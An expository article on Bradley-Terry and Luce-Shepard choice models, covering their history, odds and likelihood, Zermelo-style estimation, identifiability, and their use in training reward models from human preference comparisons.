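# Bradley-Terry and Luce-Shepard models: from choices between two options to graded judgements

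## From comparisons and ratings to a numerical scale

The Bradley-Terry model and the Luce-Shepard choice rule are mathematical models of how people choose. Both explain judgements such as "this answer is better than that one" by giving every item a number. The higher an item's number is compared with its rivals', the more often the models predict people will pick it. The numbers can't be observed directly, so statisticians estimate them from the choices. Psychologists and statisticians built models of this family between the 1920s and the 1960s to measure qualities that no instrument can measure, such as the excellence of a piece of handwriting. AI developers now use them to turn people's opinions of a system's outputs into a training signal.

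In the simplest case, a person chooses between two options. Many questionnaires also ask how much better the preferred option is, with labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". Researchers extend the models to such answers in two main ways, which make different assumptions about how a person chooses a label.

### The same comparison on two occasions

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A language model had written one answer in each pair with access to the participant's personal details and the other without. Participants gave each pair one of five labels. They could call either answer "much better" or "slightly better" than the other, or call the two "about the same". A person who supplies such judgements, or a program that does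 so in a person's place, is called an *annotator*. A judgement made on an ordered scale is called a *graded judgement*.

Ten of the participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when the first answer had been "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when it had been "slightly better". This difference is in the expected direction, but it is only about 1.4 times its standard error and comes from only ten people. The researchers still relied on it. They fitted and tested their model on the 291 "much better" judgements, using only which side had won, and set aside the other 382 in which an annotator had preferred a side. A model that allowed for slight preferences might have made some use of those 382 judgements.

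Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran a longer test of the same kind in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated six pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of the listed facts to make repeats harder to recognise. In the second of their two studies, 82 participants gave their own usual answer 99.0% of the time on an easy pair, in which one patient would gain 20 years of life and the other 5. On the three pairs designed to divide opinion, the figure was between 85.8% and 87.9%. Answers were also less consistent on pairs that participants found difficult.

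*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, expertise, fatigue and interface design among the factors that shift human judgements, and adds that an annotator's labels can drift over time. Annotators also disagree with one another. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time on average.

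### A hidden reward plus randomness

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone attributed inconsistent judgements to fluctuating impressions. An observer's impression of the excellence of a handwriting specimen, for example, varies from one occasion to the next, and the specimen's place on the scale is the impression it produces most often. When comparing two specimens, the observer picks whichever makes the better impression at that moment. The closer together the two lie on the scale, the more often the fluctuations reverse their order. The kidney judgements fit this account well, since they were almost perfectly stable on the easy pairs and much less stable on the hard ones.

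An item's place on the scale is a hidden number that a model assigns to it to explain people's judgements. Machine-learning researchers call this number a *reward*, and economists call it a *utility*. Thurstone called his scale "at best an artificial construct" and pointed out that its zero is arbitrary; he suggested placing one specimen at zero and using the spread of its impressions as the unit. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. Only the *reward difference*, written s, is meaningful, and only relative to the size of the fluctuations. It is the reward of the first item minus the reward of the second.

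The randomness in such a model stands for every influence on a judgement that the model leaves out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept this up to a point. They grant that an annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference, and that training an AI system on it can be defensible. But they object that two other situations can produce the same data. The annotator may have no preference and answer only because the task requires it, or her answers may depend on a feature that the model ought to ignore, such as the order of presentation. If A always appears on the left, for example, the 75% may reflect a habit of picking the left-hand option. Shuffling the positions, as Boerstler and colleagues did, corrects for that habit but not for the lack of a preference.

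Thurstone defined his scale so that a single observer's impressions follow a bell curve. To pool the answers of many annotators, he had to assume that the group's impressions do too, which he thought safe if the group is not "split in some curious way". The kidney study contains such a split. One pair of patients divided the participants 53 to 47, yet on average each participant gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. If they had all been tossing a nearly fair coin, that figure would have been about 60%, because ten or twenty tosses usually land more often on one side than the other. So most of the division was between people with fairly settled, opposite views. Fitting a single reward for each patient to the pooled answers would give the two patients almost equal rewards, which describes the group's vote much better than it describes most members' views.

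### What an ordered scale leaves open

The five labels of the chatbot study are ordered, but their wording doesn't fix the distance from one to the next. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, called such a scale *ordinal*. His example is the hardness of minerals, where a harder mineral scratches a softer one and the numbers record only the ranking. Replacing the numbers on an ordinal scale with any others that keep the order loses no information. On an *interval* scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured, though the zero is a convention.

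The numbers assigned to graded answers can change which system comes out ahead on average, even when they preserve the order of the labels. Suppose an annotator compares an assistant with a rival on three questions and answers "much better", "slightly worse" and "slightly worse". With the usual scores of 2, −1 and −1, the average is 0 and the two systems tie. If "much better" scores 3 instead, the average is about 0.33 and the assistant wins. If it scores 1.5, the average is about −0.17 and the assistant loses. The median answer is "slightly worse" under all three scorings.

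Stevens did not want to forbid averages of ordinal data, and granted that they often lead to fruitful results. Statisticians have argued ever since about whether his scale types should govern the choice of statistical method, and Velleman and Wilkinson argue against it in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. The arithmetic above does not depend on that dispute. Differences between rewards have meaning, as differences between temperatures do, but the labels only have an order. To infer rewards from labels, one has to supply a rule that connects "slightly" and "much" with reward differences, and then check the rule against data.

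### Odds, log-odds and likelihood

Any such rule must turn a reward difference, which can be any number, into a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1. The usual method uses odds. The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 0.75/0.25 = 3, or "three to one". The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 1.10. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.25 has log-odds of about −1.10. Log-odds can take any value, so they can match any reward difference.

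The *logistic function* makes the return journey from log-odds to probability:

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

Here exp(−s) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power −s. The function gives σ(0) = 0.5, σ(1) ≈ 0.73, σ(2) ≈ 0.88 and σ(3) ≈ 0.95. Each further unit of s multiplies the odds by e but adds less and less to the probability. The Bradley-Terry model treats the reward difference as the log-odds that the annotator picks the first item, so a difference of 1.10 means a 75% chance.

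In practice, researchers observe the choices but not the rewards, so they estimate the rewards using the *likelihood*, which is the probability a candidate model assigns to the observed data. Suppose an annotator judges the same pair four times, each time independently, and picks A, A, B, A. If her chance of picking A is 0.5, the probability of this sequence is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625. If the chance is 0.75, the probability is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.105. At 0.9, it falls to about 0.073. The likelihood is highest at 0.75, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward difference is about 1.10.

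The product of thousands of probabilities is too small to work with easily, so researchers usually add up the negative logarithms of the probabilities instead. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) defines the *loss* of a single judgement as −log P, where P is the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice. A choice with a probability of 75% has a loss of 0.29, and one with a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39. Minimising the total loss gives the rewards with the greatest likelihood.

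### Reward learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high numerical score, called the reward. For many tasks the reward is hard to write down, so researchers instead learn it from people's demonstrations, examples of the desired end state, or preferences (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the preference method to simulated robots and Atari games. Annotators first compare pairs of short video clips of the system's behaviour. A neural network, the *reward model*, then learns to give each clip a reward so that the differences in reward predict the comparisons. Finally, the system trains to earn a high predicted reward. Developers of chatbots follow the same steps with written answers instead of clips, and call this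 reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because the system trains on the reward model's numbers and not on the annotators' answers, a mistaken assumption about how annotators choose can directly affect the system's behaviour.

### What the names refer to

The *Bradley-Terry model*, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952, describes a choice between two options. The *Luce choice rule*, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, covers any number of options. In both, each option has a positive weight, and the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Two options with weights 3 and 1 have probabilities of 75% and 25%. Adding a third option with weight 1 lowers the first option's probability to 60%.

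Luce's rule does not require the weights to come from rewards. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, first state the rule with arbitrary positive weights, then add the assumption that each weight is the exponential of a reward. They call only the second version the "Luce-Shepard choice rule". If the rewards can take any value, the exponential changes nothing, because every positive number is the exponential of some number. It becomes a substantive assumption when the reward is defined separately, for example as a sum of points over a video clip. Economists call the exponential version logit choice, and Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, note that neuroscientists and cognitive psychologists routinely use it as the "softmax function".

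In *Stimulus and response generalization* (1957), Roger Shepard modelled the mistakes people make when they must give each of several stimuli its own response. He assumed that the probability of confusing two stimuli falls exponentially with the psychological distance between them, that people confuse responses in the same way, and that the two kinds of confusion occur independently. His model also uses an exponential, but applies it to distance rather than value.

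Psychologists combined Shepard's idea with Luce's to model how people pick a response label. Nosofsky (1985), in *Luce's choice model and Thurstone's categorical judgment model compared*, applied the model to an experiment in which two listeners had to identify tones of eight different loudnesses. The probability that a listener picks a label is proportional to her bias towards that label multiplied by the similarity between the tone she heard and the label's tone. With only two labels and equal bias, if the tone has a similarity of 1 to the correct label's tone and 0.5 to the other's, she answers correctly two times in three. If her bias towards the wrong label doubles, she is right only half the time, although the tones sound the same to her. *Luce-Shepard response model* is a convenient name for this model, though Nosofsky calls it Luce's choice model and credits its original formulation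 to Shepard.

Machine-learning papers use the name but leave out similarity and bias. Christiano and colleagues describe their formula for choosing between two clips as a special case of the "Luce-Shephard [sic] choice rule". Knox and colleagues use "Luce-Shepard choice rule" for the same exponential assumption. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) reverses the names to "Shepard-Luce". *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) uses "Luce choice rule" but cites Shepard's 1957 paper for it.

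Christiano and colleagues and Knox and colleagues both apply the Luce-Shepard rule to comparisons of two clips, not to a rating scale. Their annotators could prefer either clip or call the two equal, and those of Christiano and colleagues could also decline to compare them. The loss counts an answer of "equal" as half a vote for each clip, so the model gives that answer no probability of its own. When the description of a reward model mentions Luce-Shepard, a reader can usually infer that choice probabilities are proportional to exponentiated rewards, but not how the model handles an answer of "slightly better".

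## The Bradley-Terry model of a choice between two

Many statisticians call the weight of item i in the Bradley-Terry model its *strength* and write it as π_i (the letter has nothing to do with circles). The probability that an annotator prefers item i to item j is

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The odds that i beats j are therefore π_i/π_j.

Machine-learning papers usually write the model with rewards:

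P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j)

The two formulas agree when each item's reward is the natural logarithm of its strength. Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by π_i gives 1/(1 + π_j/π_i). If π_i = exp(r_i) and π_j = exp(r_j), then π_j/π_i equals exp(−(r_i − r_j)), and the fraction is the logistic function of r_i − r_j. For example, strengths of 3 and 1 correspond to rewards of about 1.10 and 0, and both formulas give 75%. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes Bradley and Terry advising researchers to use the logarithms when discussing how far apart items are.

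### Chess players and roast pork

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in the late 1920s as a way of rating chess players who had not all played each other equally often. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo simply asserted the formula and tried it on the New York tournament of 1924. The paper had little influence for about 25 years. Bradley and Terry did not cite it in 1952, and Glickman thinks they may not have known of it.

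Their problem came from food research. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traced his interest to taste tests, in which judging a few samples at a time is easier and tires the senses less. One example in the 1952 paper compares roast pork from pigs on three diets. Chess players returned to the model in the 1960s through Arpad Elo's rating system, which the World Chess Federation later adopted.

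### What the model commits one to

Only the difference between rewards matters, so rewards of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as rewards of 1 and 0. The model also treats comparisons as independent once the rewards are known, so ten answers from one person count the same as one answer from each of ten people.

Because the odds are ratios of strengths, they multiply along a chain. Suppose A beats B 8 times in 10, which is odds of 4, and B beats C 7 times in 10, which is odds of 7/3. The odds that A beats C are then

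π_A/π_C = (π_A/π_B) × (π_B/π_C) = 4 × 7/3 ≈ 9.3

or a probability of about 90%. In terms of rewards, the differences of 1.39 and 0.85 add up to 2.23, and σ(2.23) is about 0.90. Nobody has to compare A with C to get this figure. It is a rough one, though. With only ten comparisons per pair, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 99%.

A weaker property, *strong stochastic transitivity*, follows from the same addition. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In the example, that means at least 80%, so a result of 85% for A against C would satisfy the property but not match the Bradley-Terry figure of 90%. Preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, violate both the property and the model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry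 model*, show that the property belongs to a whole family of models based on reward differences, and that the logistic function is only one of the curves these models can use.

Ten items form 45 pairs, and without a model each pair needs its own probability. With these commitments, the Bradley-Terry model describes all 45 with nine free numbers, one fewer than the number of items. Because it has fewer free numbers than pairs, data can contradict it. Bradley tested it on a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons in all. Tasters preferred version 1 to version 2 in 28 of 140 comparisons, and the fitted model predicts about 24. The other pairs were about as close, and chance alone would produce a worse overall fit roughly a third of the time. This was a mild test, because the tasters compared only five of the six pairs and the model used three free numbers to fit them.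 But Bradley wrote that the model usually fitted well in his fairly extensive experience of food and consumer tests. Where it failed, one item often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have swayed people whenever that item was in the pair.

### Why this formula

Many other curves could turn a reward difference into a probability. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen arguments that lead to the Bradley-Terry curve.

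I. J. Good's 1955 argument starts from the assumption that odds multiply along chains. Any item can serve as a reference, and every other item's reward is its log-odds of beating the reference. Under this assumption, the log-odds of i against j are those of i against the reference plus those of the reference against j. That sum is r_i − r_j, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

Hamilton and colleagues relate Thomas Jech's justification for multiplying odds when A and C never meet. Suppose A plays B and B plays C. If A beats B and B beats C, this counts as a victory for A over C. If B beats A and C beats B, it counts as a victory for C over A. All other results are ignored. With the rates used above, A gets a victory with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and C with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the ratio is again 9.3. Jech considered this the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete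 tournament, a claim Hamilton and colleagues call "a little bold". The rule for indirect victories is reasonable, but the results of real matches between A and C need not follow it.

Bühlmann and Huber reached the model in 1963 from a demand about evidence. They required that, once the schedule of comparisons is known, each item's total number of wins should contain everything the data can reveal about the strengths. Imagine that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, and then reverse all three results. Every item still has one win, so the two sets of results must be equally probable:

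P(A beats B) × P(B beats C) × P(C beats A) = P(B beats A) × P(C beats B) × P(A beats C)

Rearranging this equation gives the multiplication of odds, and the rest follows as in Good's argument. The demand implies that, with the schedule fixed, a win over the strongest opponent raises a player's estimated strength no more than a win over the weakest, which many sports fans would dislike.

The maximum-entropy argument, which Henery published in 1986 and Joe in 1988, looks for the least committal probabilities that match the win totals. *Entropy* measures uncertainty. For a single comparison with probability p it is

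−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is greatest at p = 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. Add this up over all the comparisons and make the sum as large as possible, on the condition that each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Without the condition, every probability would be 0.5. With it, the standard method (Lagrange multipliers) attaches a number to each item's condition. Raising p slightly for i against j changes the entropy by log((1 − p)/p), which is minus the log-odds, and moves expected wins from j to i. At the maximum, this change has to balance the difference between the numbers attached to i and j. The log-odds of every pair are therefore a difference of two numbers, one for each item, as the Bradley-Terry model requires.

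This makes the model a sensible default for a statistician who knows only the win totals, but it is not evidence about how people choose. Luce doubted that maximum entropy applied to choice. The arguments of Good and of Bühlmann and Huber also do not support each other as two independent experiments would, because they arrive at the same equation about odds.

Thurstone's fluctuating impressions lead to a slightly different curve. In Case V, the simplest version of his model, the impressions of every item follow bell curves of equal spread and vary independently. The difference between two impressions then follows a bell curve √2 times as wide, and the probability that i beats j is Φ((S_i − S_j)/√2), where S is an item's place on Thurstone's scale and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For the chain from A to C, this model predicts 91.4%, against 90.3% for Bradley-Terry.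 Few data sets could distinguish the two models, and Bradley noted that they give very similar results in applications, citing a comparison on tests of typewriter carbon paper. The predictions differ more when one item is much stronger than the other. If five items form a chain in which each beats the next 75% of the time, the last should beat the first about once in 82 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and about once in 290 under Thurstone. Replacing the bell curves of the impressions with Gumbel distributions gives the Bradley-Terry curve exactly.

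### Estimating the strengths

Let w_ij be the number of times item i beat item j. The log-likelihood of all the results is the sum, over every ordered pair, of

w_ij × log(π_i / (π_i + π_j))

Setting its derivative to zero shows that, at the maximum, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number, the same condition as in the maximum-entropy argument. If W_i is the total number of wins for item i and m_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j, the condition rearranges to

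π_i = W_i / (sum over j of m_ij / (π_i + π_j))

Because π_i appears on both sides of this equation, Zermelo's method solves it by iteration. It puts a guess into the right-hand side, takes the result as a better guess, and repeats. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, gives a short proof that updating the strengths one after another in this way raises the likelihood until it reaches the maximum, provided one exists.

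For example, in the roast pork data, two judges each compared every pair of diets five times, so each pair has ten comparisons. Diet 1 won 8 times, diet 2 won 12 times and diet 3 won 10 times. The calculation starts with a strength of 1/3 for each diet. The sum for diet 1 is then 10/(2/3) + 10/(2/3) = 30, and its new strength is 8/30, or about 0.267. Diets 2 and 3 get 12/30 and 10/30. In the next round, the sum for diet 1 is 10/(0.267 + 0.400) + 10/(0.267 + 0.333), or about 31.7, and 8/31.7 is about 0.253. Rescaling the three new strengths to add up to 1 changes this to 0.252.

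| Round | Diet 1 | Diet 2 | Diet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.267 | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.252 | 0.418 | 0.329 |
| 3 | 0.249 | 0.424 | 0.327 |
| 4 | 0.248 | 0.426 | 0.326 |
| Final | 0.248 | 0.427 | 0.325 |

According to the final strengths, diet 2 beats diet 1 about 63% of the time, but neither judge's answers fit that figure. As in the kidney study, the pooled scale hides a disagreement between people. Diet 1 won only one of its ten comparisons with the first judge but seven of ten with the second. Bradley tested whether the judges could share a single set of strengths. If they did, a disagreement this large would arise only about 1.5% of the time, by the usual large-sample approximation.

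Zermelo's method can be slow when there are many items. Newman rearranged the same condition into a different update:

new π_i = (sum over j of w_ij π_j / (π_i + π_j)) / (sum over j of w_ji / (π_i + π_j))

Newman's method reaches the same answer, in some cases over a hundred times faster. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, found that this speed depends on updating the strengths one at a time and using each new value immediately. If all the strengths are updated together, the method may never settle. For example, suppose A has beaten B three times and lost once, so the correct ratio of A's strength to B's is 3. Newman's formula sets A's strength to three times B's, and B's to a third of A's. Starting from equal strengths, updating both together gives a ratio of 9, then 1, then 9 again, without end. Updating A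 first gives 3 immediately, and updating B then leaves the ratio unchanged.

### The zero point and runaway estimates

Multiplying every strength by ten or adding the same constant to every reward leaves every probability unchanged. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data could in principle determine it. In this model, reward differences are identifiable but rewards are not, so the overall level has to be set by convention. The table follows Bradley and Terry in making the strengths add up to 1. Newman instead sets their geometric mean to 1, which is the same as making the rewards add up to 0, so that a strength equals the odds of beating an average item. On that scale the three diets have strengths of about 0.76, 1.31 and 1.00, and rewards of −0.27, 0.27 and 0.

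One convention is enough to fix the rewards only if the comparisons link all the items, directly or through other items. If the items fall into two groups and no item in one is compared with an item in the other, adding 5 to every reward in one group changes none of the predictions for the observed pairs.

Even when the items are linked, the estimates may diverge to infinity. Suppose A has beaten B five times out of five. The probability of this result is about 0.21 if A's reward exceeds B's by 1, 0.78 if it does so by 3, and 0.97 if it does so by 5. Every increase in the difference raises the likelihood, so no finite difference maximizes it. The same happens whenever one group of items never loses to the rest. Fang and colleagues cite a condition that Ford published in 1957: finite estimates exist if and only if, however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group has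 beaten some item in the other.

Bradley worked through such a case by altering his taste-test data so that versions 2 and 3 always beat versions 1 and 4. The strengths of 1 and 4 shrink to zero. The data still rank the versions within each group, because version 2 beat version 3 by 46 to 17 and version 4 beat version 1 by 34 to 23. But they can't determine the distance between the groups.

The usual remedy is to add an assumption that discourages extreme values. Newman assumes in advance that an item's probability of beating an average item is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. This has the same effect as giving every item one extra win and one extra loss against an average opponent. An item that has beaten an average opponent five times out of five then has an estimated probability of winning of 6/7, or about 86%, instead of 100%.

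### From a table of items to a network

Fitting a separate reward for each item works for four foods or a few hundred chess players, because each appears in many comparisons. In chatbot data, each item is typically a unique pair of a prompt and a response, as *ResponseRank* (2025) points out, and it may appear in only one comparison. If each response had its own reward, every response that won its only comparison would get an infinite reward. Developers instead fit a function r(x, y), which calculates a reward from the prompt x and the response y. All the comparisons help to fit this function, and it can score responses that no annotator has seen.

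The function is usually a modified language model. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers replace the final layer, which predicts the next word or word fragment (token), with a layer that outputs one number. A language model represents each token internally as a list of numbers (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B), and the new layer computes a weighted sum of such a list. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe uses only the output at the response's last token. If developers trained only the new layer's weights, the task would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' last-token lists, but they usually train the whole network.

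For a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

This is the previous section's loss for a single judgement, with the Bradley-Terry probability filled in. It is about 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Training pushes the two rewards apart in proportion to 1 − σ(s), where s is the preferred response's lead. This is the probability the model gave to the rejected response, which is 0.5 for equal rewards, 0.12 for a lead of 2 and 0.88 for a deficit of 2. Pairs that the network already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little influence on training.

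Estimates can also grow without limit when a network computes the rewards. If the network ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its rewards lowers the loss further. The size of its reward differences then depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large values, as well as on the annotators' answers.

The zero point also becomes harder to fix. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, never responses to different prompts, so adding any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt x to the scores leaves the loss unchanged. This does no harm when a developer picks the best of several answers to one question, but it can matter when the developer filters a large pool of answers to many questions. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained otherwise identical networks, some of which also learned to match the average human rating of each prompt's responses.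 Among the larger networks, with 1.7 billion parameters, those without this extra target were slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%). But when each network kept the 30% of answers it scored highest across all prompts, the answers kept by the networks without the extra target had an average human rating 0.12 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. In a separate experiment, networks trained with the Bradley-Terry loss fell 0.18 points short of those with the extra target.

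In practice, however, the amounts c(x) are not arbitrary. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested three published reward models trained on pairwise preferences. They subtracted the average score of other answers to the same prompt from each answer's score, which removes c(x) and keeps every ranking within a prompt. The answers then selected from the pool were 0.15 to 0.33 points worse. The models had apparently learned something about which prompts have good answers, even though the loss did not require it.

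## Luce's rule for more than two options

When annotators pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two, a model has to divide the probability among all four. Luce's rule divides it in proportion to the options' weights. Luce derived the rule from an assumption about how choices from a large menu relate to choices from a smaller one. Later writers call this assumption *Luce's choice axiom*.

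### The choice axiom

According to the axiom, the probability of choosing an option from a menu M is the probability of choosing it from a smaller menu N, multiplied by the probability that the choice from M falls somewhere in N. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm write this as an equation that must hold for every menu N that lies inside M and contains a:

P(a from M) = P(a from N) × (sum over b in N of P(b from M))

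Suppose people offered A, B and C choose them 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. Then 80% of the choices are A or B. Under the axiom, people offered only A and B will choose A with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

The ratio rule follows in one step. Let U be the menu of all the options, and let the weight of each option be its probability of being the choice from U, so that v(a) = P(a from U). Assume that none of these weights is zero. Applying the axiom with U as the larger menu and M as the smaller one gives v(a) = P(a from M) × (sum over b in M of v(b)), and therefore

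P(a from M) = v(a) / (sum over b in M of v(b))

With only two options this is v(a)/(v(a) + v(b)), the Bradley-Terry model with weights in place of strengths.

Data from pairs alone can't test the axiom. The only smaller menus inside a pair contain a single option, which people choose with certainty, so the equation is true whatever they prefer. Pairs are constrained instead by the condition from the previous section, that the probabilities around a circle of choices have the same product in both directions. In 2024, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm extended this condition to menus of any size and proved that a set of choice probabilities fits Luce's rule exactly when the products agree around every circle of overlapping menus. For example, suppose people choose among A, B and C, and also between each of them and D. If A beats D more often than B does, the rule requires people to choose A more often than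 B from the menu of three. Without the menu of three, the data would contain no circle, so no result could contradict the rule.

### Irrelevant alternatives and the parameter β

Dividing one option's probability by another's cancels the sum, which leaves v(a)/v(b). This ratio doesn't depend on which other options are available, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA. In the example, people choose A three times as often as B whether or not C is available. Adding C reduces the probability of each by a fifth of its original value.

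In the softmax version of the rule, each weight is the exponential of a reward multiplied by the rationality parameter β:

P(i) = exp(β r_i) / (sum over j of exp(β r_j))

The parameter sets how consistently the annotator chooses the better option. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the probabilities are as follows.

| | A (reward 2) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
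| β = 3 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

The odds of A against B are exp(β), or about 2.7 in the first row and 20 in the second. At β = 0 all three options are equally likely, and as β grows A's share approaches 100%. Researchers can't estimate β and the size of the rewards separately from choices alone, because β = 3 with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 makes the same predictions as β = 1 with rewards of 6, 3 and 0. They therefore often fix β at 1 when estimating rewards. In simulations where the rewards are known, they can use β to set how noisy the annotators are.

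### Gumbel noise

In Thurstone's model, each option makes an impression of fluctuating strength, and the person chooses the option with the strongest impression. Luce's rule also follows from this model if the fluctuations are independent and have a *Gumbel distribution*, which has a single peak and a longer tail on the right. The probability that a standard Gumbel variable falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

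Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley discovered this, and Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof. It uses the fact that if Y is a positive random number with P(Y > y) = exp(−y), then −log Y has a standard Gumbel distribution. Take β = 1, so that v_i = exp(r_i). The noisy reward of option i is

r_i − log Y_i = −log(Y_i / v_i)

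so the option with the largest noisy reward is the one with the smallest Y_i/v_i. Think of Y_i/v_i as the time at which an alarm clock rings. The probability that clock i is still silent at time t is exp(−v_i t), and its probability density of ringing at t is v_i exp(−v_i t). Multiplying this density by the probability that all the other clocks are still silent gives

v_i exp(−t × (sum over j of v_j))

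Integrating over all times t gives v_i divided by the sum of the weights, which is Luce's rule.

A larger β means less noise. *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a textbook chapter, gives the variance of a Gumbel distribution as π²/(6μ²), where the scale parameter μ corresponds to β here. The standard deviation of the noise is therefore about 1.28 at β = 1 and 0.43 at β = 3.

Luce asked in 1959 which noise distributions lead to his rule, and Yellott answered this for noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every option. If people choose only between pairs, Gumbel noise and some other distributions all lead to the rule, though Yellott calls the others "not at all appealing". If people also choose from menus of three, only Gumbel noise does. A good fit to paired comparisons is therefore no evidence that Luce's rule will hold for larger menus. The result requires independence.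 Adding the same random amount to every option's impression never changes which is largest, so if the noise may be correlated, infinitely many distributions make the same predictions.

Yellott also showed that, if the noise is independent, a much weaker assumption than Luce's axiom implies that the noise is Gumbel. Suppose someone chooses one drink from a table with a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. It seems reasonable to assume that her chance of choosing coffee would stay the same if the table held ten identical servings of each. Gumbel noise guarantees this, because the largest of ten independent Gumbel impressions has the same distribution as a single one shifted up by log 10, and this shift is the same for all three drinks. With bell curves, the largest of ten impressions varies less than a single one, so she chooses her favourite drink more often as the number of servings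 grows.

### Rankings

An annotator may also put all the options in order. The *Plackett-Luce model* treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best option by Luce's rule, then the best of those remaining, and so on. With the rewards above and β = 1, the probability of the order A, B, C is

7.39/(7.39 + 2.72 + 1) × 2.72/(2.72 + 1) ≈ 0.665 × 0.731 ≈ 0.486

The reverse order, C, B, A, has a probability of about 0.024. A ranking of four answers counts as three choices, the first from all four answers, the second from the remaining three and the third from the last two, and its loss is the sum of the three losses. If an annotator names only the top two, the product has only two factors. Fang and colleagues note that sorting the options by their rewards plus Gumbel noise produces the same probabilities.

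The probability of a ranking depends on whether the annotator starts from the best option or the worst. If she starts from the worst and picks each "worst" with a probability proportional to exp(−r), the order A, C, B has a probability of about 22%, compared with 18% when she starts from the best. Two annotators with the same rewards could therefore produce different patterns of rankings because they fill in the form in a different order.

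### The red bus and the blue bus

The best-known objection to the axiom comes from the economist Gerard Debreu. *Debreu's choice model* recounts that he criticised Luce's rule in 1960 with what became known as the red-bus/blue-bus example. Commuters choose between a car and a blue bus, and half take each. The bus company then adds a red bus, identical except for its colour. Since the three options have equal weights, Luce's rule gives each a third, as Bierlaire works out in *Nested logit models*. The car's share therefore falls from 50% to 33%. One would expect half the commuters to keep driving and the rest to split between the buses, 25% each. The ratio of car to blue bus would then rise from 1 to 2, but IIA requires it to stay at 1.

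Replacing the Gumbel noise with normal noise doesn't help, because three options with equal rewards and independent, identically distributed noise each win a third of the time. The faulty assumption is independence, since whatever makes a commuter like the red bus this morning also makes her like the blue one. If the two buses share their noise, commuters still choose the car half the time. A *nested logit* model allows for this by grouping similar options, here the two buses, and letting the noise be correlated within a group.

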